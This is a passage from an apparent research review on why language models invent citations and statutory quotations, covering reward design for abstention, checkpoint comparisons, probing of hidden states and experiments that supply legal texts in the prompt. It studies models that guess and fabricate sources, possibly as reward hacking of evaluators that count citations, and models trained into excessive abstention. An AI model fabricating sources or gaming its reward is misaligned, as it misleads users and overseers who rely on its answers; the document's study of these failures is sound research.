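The other objection is that developers also train models to abstain. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank an admission of uncertainty above a confident error, and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for biomedical references described earlier. Supporters of the incentive view accept this. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, its co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, but he complained that current evaluations penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Developers who train models to be cautious therefore accept lower leaderboard rankings.

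### What happens when the scoring changes

Wei and colleagues also tested the scoring argument directly by training the same two models by reinforcement learning with two different rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer.

The training method samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one false answer. Under the binary reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores 0 and the false answer scores −1. The abstention is above the average of −0.5, so training makes it more likely.

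The table shows average results on the four benchmarks when the models answered from memory. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting correct and false answers.

| Model and training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
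| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Only the reward differed between the two training runs, so the comparison is strong evidence that scoring affects guessing. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward cut false answers by more than two-thirds, but it also lowered correct answers by about 6 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. Compared with the untrained models, correct answers fell by only 1 point for Llama and 4 for Qwen.

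A ternary reward still encourages some guessing. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right, so abstaining scores higher only when p is below 50%. That corresponds to t = 0.5 in the scoring argument, a low standard for a legal brief. *TIAR* instead proposes a reward for abstaining that falls as more of the model's sampled attempts succeed, from 1 if they all fail to −1 if they are all correct.

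Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups of responses contain only false answers and abstentions, and each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the scores no longer differ and learning stops, even on questions the model could have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to the proposal to penalise errors.

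In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the effect of rewarding "I don't know" depended on the model. With a reward of 0.3 for that answer on multiple-choice medical questions, the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 declined every question, while Qwen3-4B declined 41.0%. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from at most 67.5% to about 49%. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone did not reduce false answers, because the model so rarely wrote "I don't know" that there was almost nothing to reward. Requests for citations are also open-ended, and most of the models in the biomedical test hardly ever declined one.

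Models can also learn to admit uncertainty while losing few correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that gave 1 point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and it was as accurate as before when it had to answer. A model could get the full reward by declining every question, but training also penalised large departures from the original model's behaviour, which probably prevented this.

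These experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues tested frontier models on SimpleQA without retraining them. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The false-answer figures below are the accuracy minus the score when each wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | False, normal use | False, with the check | Correct, normal use | Correct, with the check |
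|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

All four models made fewer errors but would have dropped in an accuracy ranking. Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Changing the instructions is therefore not enough to stop these models from guessing.

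### Where the two views differ

The memory and incentive views are compatible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that false statements originate in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, and persist because of how developers score models afterwards. To test whether incentives have an effect of their own, an experimenter has to vary training or prompting while keeping the model's knowledge roughly the same. The table lists what each view predicts.

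| Comparison | Memory alone | Incentives as well |
|---|---|---|
| A base model before and after post-training | Similar fabrication rates | More fabrication afterwards, if training gives credit for unchecked citations |
| The same model with and without a request for citations | Base and post-trained models react alike | Post-trained models react more strongly |
| Two models that recall equally little | Similar rates | Possibly very different rates, depending on their training |
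| Training that penalises errors more than abstention | Little change | Less fabrication and more abstention |
| Obscure real works and works that do not exist | Similar rates, because the model can recall neither | Different rates, according to Naboulsi |

The last comparison is the least convincing. Naboulsi reasons that the honest answer differs between an obscure work and an invented one, so a model that responds to incentives should treat them differently. But a model that can't distinguish the two can't do that, whatever its training rewarded. Requests for citations are also an ambiguous test, because instruction-following would also make post-trained models react more strongly to them.

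Changing the penalty is the cleanest test, and Wei and colleagues' results favour the incentive view for factual questions. Repeating the test for citations would require a program that checks during training whether each cited work exists. If that program flagged real works as fabricated as often as Naboulsi's pipeline did, the model could learn to withhold real citations too, especially of obscure works that are hard to find.

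## Testing memory against training incentives

An experimenter who cannot retrain a model can compare the versions its developers saved during training. Naboulsi did this with openly released models. He registered his predictions and analysis plan in May 2026, before questioning any of the models, and reported the results in November.

Besides the 300 trap questions described earlier, his 900 questions include two groups of 300 about real works, divided equally among the same three fields (US federal case law, academic research and medicine):

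- **Well-known works** include papers with more than 1,000 citations and Supreme Court decisions that at least 100 later documents cite.
- **Obscure works** exist, but only 2 to 49 later works cite them.

All the real works date from before 2023, so they are old enough to have been in every model's training data.

If poor memory alone caused fabrication, a model should fabricate at similar rates on obscure works and traps, since it can recall neither. Naboulsi expected training incentives to produce different rates for the two, and he predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on obscure works.

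He tested three families of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the intermediate versions (checkpoints) as well as the finished ones. OLMo 2 has 13 billion parameters, and the two Tülu 3 models start from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each family has a base model, a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference optimisation, and a final release. Each of the 12 checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, which makes 43,200 answers:

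- the bare question;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, and no mention of sources;
- the question with an instruction to admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source.

An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. An answer that cited nothing counted as clean, which matters a great deal for the base models.

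### Before and after post-training

On obscure works, fabrication rose from an estimated 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The rise was similar in all three model families. This table pools all the questions and prompts.

| Checkpoint | OLMo 2 13B | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 35.6% | 28.5% |
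| After preference optimisation | 49.4% | 51.1% | 40.7% |
| Final release | 48.9% | 52.8% | 40.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 60% to 68% of the total rise in each family. Reward hacking doesn't easily explain this share, because at that stage the model imitates example answers and no evaluator scores its output, although the examples may pass on habits from other models that did learn from rewards. Preference optimisation, which does depend on evaluators' preferences, added another 12 to 16 percentage points. If reward hacking in the strict sense contributed, it was probably in this smaller step.

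The prediction about obscure works failed. Naboulsi measured the rise in odds, p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% becomes 0.25 and one of 50% becomes 1. His published coefficients give the factor by which each further stage of training multiplied the odds of a fabrication:

| Field | Well-known works | Obscure works | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic research | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Medicine | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
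| Law | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The factors for obscure works are only slightly higher than those for well-known works. For academic research, the ratio between the two is 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), so there may be no difference. In academic research, fabrication rose more slowly on traps than on obscure works, perhaps because it started higher and had less room to rise, but in medicine it rose slightly faster on traps.

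The test was also weaker than planned. Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but ran only 12, which cut the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 97.5% to 73%. He noticed the shortfall after seeing the null result and then added three of the missing checkpoints. He chose them using a rule that did not depend on the estimated effect and that he fixed before generating any new answers. The three were Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

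The larger analysis, with fifteen checkpoints, had an 83% chance of detecting the expected effect. The ratio between obscure and well-known works fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), though fabrication on obscure works still rose from 8.1% to 44.8% after post-training. This is moderate evidence that post-training raises fabrication on both obscure and well-known works, rather than mainly on obscure ones.

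### What a request for citations does

Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's memory, so any difference in fabrication must have another cause. When the prompt requested two citations, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the nine post-trained checkpoints and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three base models. The difference between the two groups was large in all three fields.

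A request for citations may also produce a longer answer, which has more room for citations. The prompt asking for three paragraphs controls for this. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of their answers to it, 28.4 points below the rate for the citation prompt when questions are weighted the same way in both rates. Without Naboulsi's second round of checks, the gap would be 12.6 points, because the first round missed the most fabrications in answers to the citation prompt. Both gaps are well above the 5-point minimum he had set in advance. But a pilot with one of Anthropic's small Haiku models had shown a gap of about 2 points in the opposite direction, so the result may not extend to commercial assistants.

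The next table gives the share of answers with a fabrication in each group of questions, with base and post-trained models pooled.

| Questions | Bare question | Two citations requested | Three paragraphs requested | Told to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure works | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Traps | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

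The request for citations had its largest effect on well-known works, where fabrication should be least necessary. The number requested may be the reason, since a model that can cite the famous paper still has to produce a second citation and may not have one. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports a similar problem with longer lists, in which accuracy was highest for the first two references and then dropped sharply. When the prompt asked for 15 references instead of 5, the share of correct titles from one post-trained model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 55.2% to 34.4%.

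Fabrication in legal answers tripled, from 17.9% to 53.7%. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the increase, because it asked for "academic" citations, although the best authority for a legal point is usually a statute or court decision.

On trap questions, asking for three paragraphs produced more fabrication than asking for citations. Naboulsi does not explain why. One possible explanation is that post-trained models sometimes restate a trap question's false premise, and a long essay about a nonexistent case gives them more opportunities to cite it.

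Part of the citation prompt's effect comes from models writing more citations, so Naboulsi adjusted for the number in each answer. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the prompt had multiplied the odds of a fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. The adjustment reduced this ratio to 2.28, but the adjusted ratio is hard to interpret because the prompt itself causes models to write more citations.

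### Why base models are a weak baseline

The larger analysis also turned up a base model that did not behave like one:

| Base model | Fabrication, bare question | Fabrication, two citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Qwen2.5 72B responded to the request as the post-trained models did, and Naboulsi does not know why. Its pretraining text may already have contained many questions followed by sourced answers, which would make the distinction between base and post-trained models less clear. The effect in the post-trained models was almost unchanged, a rise from 35.2% to 74.9%. The rise in post-trained models therefore still holds, but the fall in base models holds for only three of the four.

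Even that fall does not show restraint, because the three original base models hardly cited anything and often repeated the question instead of answering it. An answer without citations counts as clean, so a response that ignores the question gets the same score as an honest refusal.

The results differ when we calculate the percentage of answers with a fabrication only among answers that cite anything. These percentages are approximate because they combine data from two of Naboulsi's tables.

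| Model | Answers that cite anything | Share of those with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B, final release | 76.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.3% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final release | 80.3% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 18.7% | 48% |
| Tülu 3 70B, final release | 84.2% | 48% |

In two of the three families, answers with citations were no more likely to contain a fabrication after post-training than before. They were more likely to in the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because each contained more citations (about 1.75, compared with 1.24 for its base model). Most of the rise in fabrication from base model to final release therefore came from citing more often. The comparison is imperfect, because a base model that seldom cites may cite on different questions than the final release does.

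*Where Fake Citations Are Made* avoids that problem by making both kinds of model write references in a fixed format. With five references per prompt, the base version of Qwen3-30B got 57.1% of titles and 19.2% of author lists right. The post-trained version got 55.2% and 15.5%. So in this pair, post-training left the model's memory for references about the same.

These results support part of each view. Poor memory explains why so many of the citations a model writes are false, but not why post-trained models write citations in roughly 80% of their answers when base models with much the same memory rarely do.

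### What permission to abstain does

The instruction to admit uncertainty cut fabrication in every group. Compared with the bare question, the rate fell by about 75% on traps and 72% on obscure works, but by only 29% on well-known works. Naboulsi describes the fall as largest for obscure works, but the fall in his published rates is larger for traps. Fabrication fell most where the models had the least to recall, so their behaviour at least roughly reflected whether they had a real source to offer.

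The instruction also removed good citations. The share of answers that cited anything fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Excluding answers with a fabrication, the share fell from about 34% to about 21%, so roughly four in ten of the apparently sound answers with sources disappeared. The effect varied widely between models. It also depends on the wording or the subject, because the models Alrajeh tested on Saudi law often guessed even though they could answer "unsure".

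### "Possibly, but not proven"

Naboulsi asks in his title whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, and his evidence is mixed. Post-trained models fabricate more, especially when asked for citations, and an evaluator that merely counted sources would prefer their answers. But he had predicted that the fabrications would concentrate on obscure works, and they did not. The three-paragraph prompt rules out length as the explanation for the effect of the prompts, but instruction-following would explain that effect as well as reward hacking does.

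The same objection applies to the instruction to admit uncertainty, which a compliant model would also obey. The study therefore supports the fairly modest claim that post-training produces models that readily supply citations, whether or not they can recall any. It does not establish whether a reward taught them to do so, and neither does the scoring argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

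The conclusion is further limited because Naboulsi tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and never ran the commercial models in his plan. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the biomedical test described earlier, so the strongest current systems may respond quite differently. The study is also a preprint by a single author. The errors in his checking pipeline, described earlier, could hardly explain the difference between 34% and 74%.

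### Probing a model's internal states

Researchers look in a model's hidden states for a difference between invented and remembered citations that its answers alone cannot show. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to predicting the next. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the states for fabricated citations from those for real ones. The probe is usually scored by its AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fabricated citation as more likely to be fabricated than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

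Naboulsi trained a probe on the hidden states of Tülu 3 8B, using 4,026 general statements, half true and half false. The probe separated other true and false statements very well, scoring 0.947, but it scored 0.434 on 4,587 of the model's own citations. Probes that he trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so the original probe did no better or worse than chance on citations.

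A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions not used in its training. Naboulsi checked whether it had learned to recognise hard questions, which tend to attract fabrications. A probe for difficulty scored only 0.522, so difficulty as he measured it explains almost none of the result. His measure was crude, though, with only five levels.

The probe's 0.886 shows that the model's states carry information that separates most fabricated citations from real ones, but not that the model uses this information or represents the citation as false. Naboulsi declines to say that the model "knows". The probe reads the states at the citation's own tokens, so it may be detecting only how certain the model was of each next token, which would indicate weak recall rather than a belief that the paper does not exist.

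The result also comes from a compressed copy of the smallest Tülu model, because the 70-billion-parameter model Naboulsi planned to use did not fit on his hardware.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* examined each field of a reference separately in another model, Qwen2.5-32B. Probes trained on a single field, such as the authors or the year, scored 0.812 to 0.922 at detecting errors in that field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields. The signal a probe uses to detect false authors is therefore nearly useless for detecting a false year. This fits the earlier finding that models often recall a title but invent the coauthors, and it is evidence against a single internal marker for invented references. Such a marker could still exist, because a simple probe trained on authors might miss a signal that all the fields share.

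The same researchers then intervened on a small set of neurons that their analysis had linked to errors. Amplifying these neurons produced more errors, while suppressing them improved accuracy, more in some fields than in others. Switching off random neurons did not produce this improvement. The linked neurons therefore help cause the errors, which a probe's score could not have established.

### Asking a model who wrote its references

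Researchers can test a model from outside, using only its answers. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models to list five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics. Web searches for the exact titles found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's 1,000 titles. For the other five models, which were older or smaller, the figure ranged from 59.6% to 76.7%.

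They then questioned each model about its own titles in separate sessions. For the direct test, they asked ten times whether the reference existed. For the indirect test, they asked three times who had written it and compared the author lists. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details rather than a yes or no. In one example, a model attributed "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to four people on one attempt and to three others on another.

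For GPT-4, agreement between the author lists separated real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878, and the best direct question reached 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking whether the reference existed. Neither method worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models or GPT-3.

Consistent answers can mislead when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The repeated answer came from a strong association between the names and the subject rather than from any memory of the invented book.

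Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model "knows" when it is inventing references, in the sense that it recalls who wrote real works but contradicts itself about who wrote invented ones. This is a weak sense of knowing, because the evidence is disagreement between several answers, and a model writing a single reference list doesn't have those answers to compare. Still, the finding weakens the idea that models fabricate references only because they haven't stored the right information. GPT-4 had enough information to flag many of the references it invented, but it still listed them as real. Agrawal and colleagues suggest on this basis that better ways of generating text might reduce fabrication without changing what the model has stored.

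### A circuit that decides whether to answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, through an approximate copy built from "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features influence which, then tested these by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

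When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of a sports figure by that name. Features associated with "can't answer" appear to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with known people and known answers suppressed these default features, and the model answered "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a sport, apparently at random.

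The same circuit is relevant to citations. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Lindsey and colleagues treat this as a hallucinated citation, but attributing a real work to the wrong person is a metadata error rather than a fabricated citation. The example helps explain why the model answered at all, but it can't show how a model composes a nonexistent title.

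Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, those features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention. Strengthening the features made it give a false answer.

On this evidence, the model answered about Karpathy because it recognised his name, although it did not recall a paper he had written. An internal signal of familiarity affects whether the model declines, but that signal concerns the person in the question, so it is a poor guide to whether the model can name one of his papers. This adds a step that the memory view lacks, in which half-remembering the subject may be what causes a model not to abstain.

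Lindsey and colleagues warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were ones where it had worked.

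They also describe fine-tuning as reducing hallucination, which seems to contradict Naboulsi. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball, but in conversation it declined to answer. The conflict arises mostly because the base models had different tasks. A base model given a sentence that breaks off before the name of a sport will tend to supply one, whereas a base model given a bare question seldom writes a citation. The training also differed. Anthropic trained Haiku to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant, and the Tülu and OLMo models may have had much less training of that kind. If so, the effect of post-training on fabrication depends on what developers train for.

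### The experiment that would decide

Naboulsi calls for a study that changes the reward during training. It could begin with one fine-tuned checkpoint and train three copies of it on the same questions, many of which ask for sources:

- The "unchecked" copy earns credit for every citation it gives.
- The "checked" copy earns credit only for citations of works that exist.
- The "neutral" copy earns the same reward for the rest of its answer, and nothing for citations.

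All three copies would start with the same memory and the same habit of following instructions. If the unchecked copy ended up fabricating much more than the neutral copy, rewarding unverified citations would be a cause of fabrication. If the two fabricated equally often, the habits from supervised fine-tuning would be enough to explain the fabrication. The checked copy would show how much a better reward can reduce fabrication. Researchers would also need to count its correct citations, in case it fabricated less only because it had stopped citing.

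## The view that supplying the text solves the problem

On the missing-text view, people get fabricated citations because they ask for a source without supplying it. When the prompt contains an Act, the model can copy the section numbers and wording, even if it hasn't memorized them. Poor memory and a tendency to guess would matter less if the model always had the text.

If this view is right, invented provisions and quotations should almost disappear once the law is in the prompt, however obscure the law is. Small models should cite about as well as large ones, because copying takes little knowledge, and the few remaining errors should be copying mistakes. To test these predictions, researchers need to ask the same model the same questions with and without the text.

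### Canadian statutes with and without the Act

Xu and colleagues ran such an experiment with 195 questions on Canadian federal law. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and a copy they had trained further on 1,530 exercises. Every training prompt contained the text of an Act, and the target answers quoted it. The test questions concerned different Acts, so the copy could not have learned those Acts' wording from this training.

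Both models answered every question once with the Act in the prompt and once without it. A program then searched the Act for each passage the models put in quotation marks, using the matching tiers described earlier. Xu and colleagues publish the number of quotations and the percentage in each class, and multiplying the two gives the approximate counts in this table. The last column gives the share of sections cited in the reference answers that the model also cited.

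| Model and condition | Quotations | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported rate | Reference sections cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, open-book | 344 | 276 | 67 | 19.5% | 78.1% |
| Trained, closed-book | 273 | 46 | 227 | 83.2% | 16.5% |
| Original, open-book | 57 | 45 | 12 | 21.1% | 57.9% |
| Original, closed-book | 184 | 6 | 178 | 96.7% | 9.8% |

When the prompt included the Act, the trained model wrote six times as many supported quotations and less than a third as many unsupported ones. Although the model was small and had almost no memory of these laws, it quoted them correctly about four times in five. This is good evidence for the missing-text view, but about one quotation in five was still unsupported.

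These are false quotations rather than fabricated citations in the sense used so far, because the Act itself exists. Xu and colleagues did not count citations of nonexistent sections.

### A quoting habit with nothing to quote

The closed-book rows look like a modest success for the extra training, which lowered the unsupported rate from 96.7% to 83.2%. The counts point the other way:

- Original model: 184 × 0.967 ≈ 178 unsupported quotations
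- Trained model: 273 × 0.832 ≈ 227 unsupported quotations

The rate fell because the trained model also wrote more supported quotations, 46 instead of 6. But across all 195 answers, it wrote 49 more false quotations than the original model did. It isn't clear where the 40 extra supported quotations came from. The program checked every passage in quotation marks, so some may be stock phrases common to many statutes, or words the model took from the question.

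The rise probably occurred because the training taught the model two things at once. The model became more likely to write something like "section 4(4) expressly states" at the right point in an argument, and better at copying the words that follow from the prompt. Whether it introduces a quotation depends on the kind of question, which is the same in both conditions, but it can copy the wording only when the prompt includes the Act. Without the Act, the model still opens the quotation marks, then fills them with wording that sounds like a statute.

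Every training prompt included the Act, so the model never saw an example of what to write without it. About one in six exercises in the full dataset left out a fact needed to settle the question, but these give practice at noticing missing facts, not a missing law. The model learned to guess by imitation, as did the models that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned. Adding closed-book exercises with the target answer "I can't quote this Act without its text" might well stop the guessing, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

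Part of the rise occurred because the original model, without the Act, often produced incomplete or malformed answers, and an answer that breaks off early has less room for quotations. The trained model kept writing fluent legal prose, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, makes its unsupported claims harder to notice.

### The Japanese bar exam

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, tested three models on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. In one setting, the prompt included sample questions and answers from earlier exams. In another, they added the text of the relevant statutes to the same samples. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the statutes.

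A law school graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as a hallucination if its name or number did not match a real source, or if it misquoted the source. The figures therefore combine fabricated citations with false quotations.

| Model | False mentions without statutes | False mentions with statutes |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |
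| GPT-4o | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |

Claude 3 Opus improved the most. Its correct mentions rose from 248 to 338, so the improvement did not come from citing less. GPT-4o's rate of false mentions fell slightly, although their number rose by one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Each setting had only 21 questions, so a few unusual answers could change the smaller differences.

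The sample answers alone led Claude 3 Opus to cite more sources and make more errors. In a third setting, with neither samples nor statutes, it mentioned 144 sources and got 21 wrong. With the samples added, it mentioned 301 and got 53 wrong. It seems to have learned from the samples to cite more, much as Xu and colleagues' model did from training. But o3 cited less with the samples, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

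Across all models and settings, 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of statutes. Choi and colleagues supplied statutes but no precedents, but this is not the main explanation for the gap, because the error rate for statutes was far below 66.9% even when no text was supplied. The settings without statutes produced 1,942 mentions. There were only 441 mentions of precedents in the whole study, so at least 1,501 of the 1,942 must have been of statutes. At most 381 of those were false, because that is the total number of false statute mentions in all settings. The error rate for statutes without any text was therefore at most 381/1,501, or 25.4%.

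Something else must explain most of the gap. A guessed article number often passes this check because an article with that number exists, as with the Saudi and Thai laws. But Japanese lawyers usually identify a precedent by its court and date, and a guessed date will hardly ever match a real decision on the point.

### Thai cases with the court's sections

The best paired figures for current models come from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who tested models on the same Thai cases both from memory and with the sections that the court had relied on. Three language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examiners' rubric, which covers both the verdict and the reasoning. An F1 score from 0 to 1 again measures how closely the model's cited sections match the court's.

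| Model | Agreement, from memory | Agreement, with sections | Grade, from memory | Grade, with sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.30 | 0.78 | 3.68 | 5.11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.20 | 0.88 | 3.34 | 5.75 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 2.71 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.95 |

From memory, Gemma recalled some Thai law and Nemotron 3 Nano almost none. When given the sections, they cited almost equally well, which fits the prediction that copying makes up for differences in memory. But Gemma's answers were still graded nearly twice as good. Having the right section in the prompt does little to help a model that can't apply it to the facts.

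The citation scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. The prompt contained only the sections that the court had used, so a model that cited all of them would score well without having to judge which were relevant.

The strongest models had less room to improve. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 8.04 with the sections. It invented none of the sections it cited from memory, so supplying the text couldn't reduce fabrication any further.

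### Why better citations do not prove that a model read the text

If a model cites a law correctly more often when the law is in the prompt, it may have copied the citation from there, but it could also have improved in other ways.

The model may have already remembered the law and needed only a reminder. This is a real possibility for the Japanese codes, which people discuss widely, but it is a poor explanation of the Canadian results, where the original model got only about six quotations right from memory. The trained model had 230 more supported quotations with the Act than without it, and these probably came from the supplied text.

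A model may also cite less. With the Act in the prompt, the original Qwen3-4B wrote 57 quotations instead of 184. Its unsupported quotations fell by 166, but its supported ones rose by only 39. Some of its improvement therefore came from quoting less, and its 21.1% error rate is weak evidence of how accurate it would be if it quoted as often as the trained model did.

Finally, supplying the text shows the model which source is relevant. A researcher on the Japanese study compiled the relevant articles with the help of published answers, so the models given the statutes also had a list of what to cite. Prompts that named the articles without quoting them would have separated the effect of the list from the effect of the wording. Xu and colleagues' test revealed less, because the prompt contained a whole Act, or a whole part of a long one, and the model still had to find the right section.

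### When the text contradicts the model's memory

A more decisive test is to change a law that the model can already state accurately, put the changed version in the prompt, and ask about it. The model will give the changed version if it copies from the prompt, or the original if it relies on memory.

Changing article numbers would suit citations best, because only the page could supply the new number. Legislatures sometimes do this themselves. According to *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), annual leave was Article 111 of Vietnam's Labor Code of 2012 and is Article 113 of the 2019 Code, in which Article 111 covers weekly breaks. Of 178 article numbers that appear in both codes, 155 now carry largely different text. An experimenter could go one step further and give a model the 2019 Code with annual leave moved to an invented Article 131:

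| Article the model cites | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 131 | The text in the prompt |
| 113 | Memory of the current Code |
| 111 | Memory of the old Code |
| Any other | A guess, or a misreading of the prompt |

It would help to know beforehand which provisions the model has memorised, because changing a provision that it can't recite creates no conflict with what it has memorised. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, has a suitable test, in which the model gets only a provision's number and has to reproduce its wording.

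The closest experiment so far changes the wording of sections of law rather than their numbers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the sections relevant to 1,670 Thai cases in two versions, the one in force when the court decided and the one in force in September 2026. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister's death. The court rejected her claim because the law at the time did not include siblings among the heirs. A later amendment added them. One model answered "no" when given the old text and "yes" when given the new one.

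They divided the cases with amended sections into two groups. In 428 cases the amendment had changed the rule that determined the answer, and in 331 it had changed only the wording, for example from "the man and the woman" to "each spouse". A model that did not use the page would get the same grade with either version.

| Type of amendment | Cases | Points lost with the current text | 95% interval |
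|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the rule | 428 | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The wording-only cases serve as a control. Even large rewordings lowered the grades by only about 0.05 points, so the grades did not fall just because the text looked different. The models' answers therefore depended on what the supplied law provided.

It is harder to judge how strongly the models depended on the supplied text. A loss of 0.45 on a ten-point scale is modest, and for amended sections overall, the models agreed with the court's verdict in 57.6% of answers with the current text and 59.2% with the old one. Many answers would have been the same under either version, since a case counts as "rule changed" if even one of its sections qualifies. The models may also have used memorized law instead of the supplied text in some answers. The experiment can't separate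 these explanations, because nobody checked which version of each section a model had memorized, and several of the models had memorized hardly any Thai law.

The citations' agreement with the court's sections differed by only 0.04, even where the rule had changed. This is mostly a limit of the measure. An amended section usually keeps its number, so a model can cite the right section but rely on the wrong version. Counting nonexistent sections would also miss this error.

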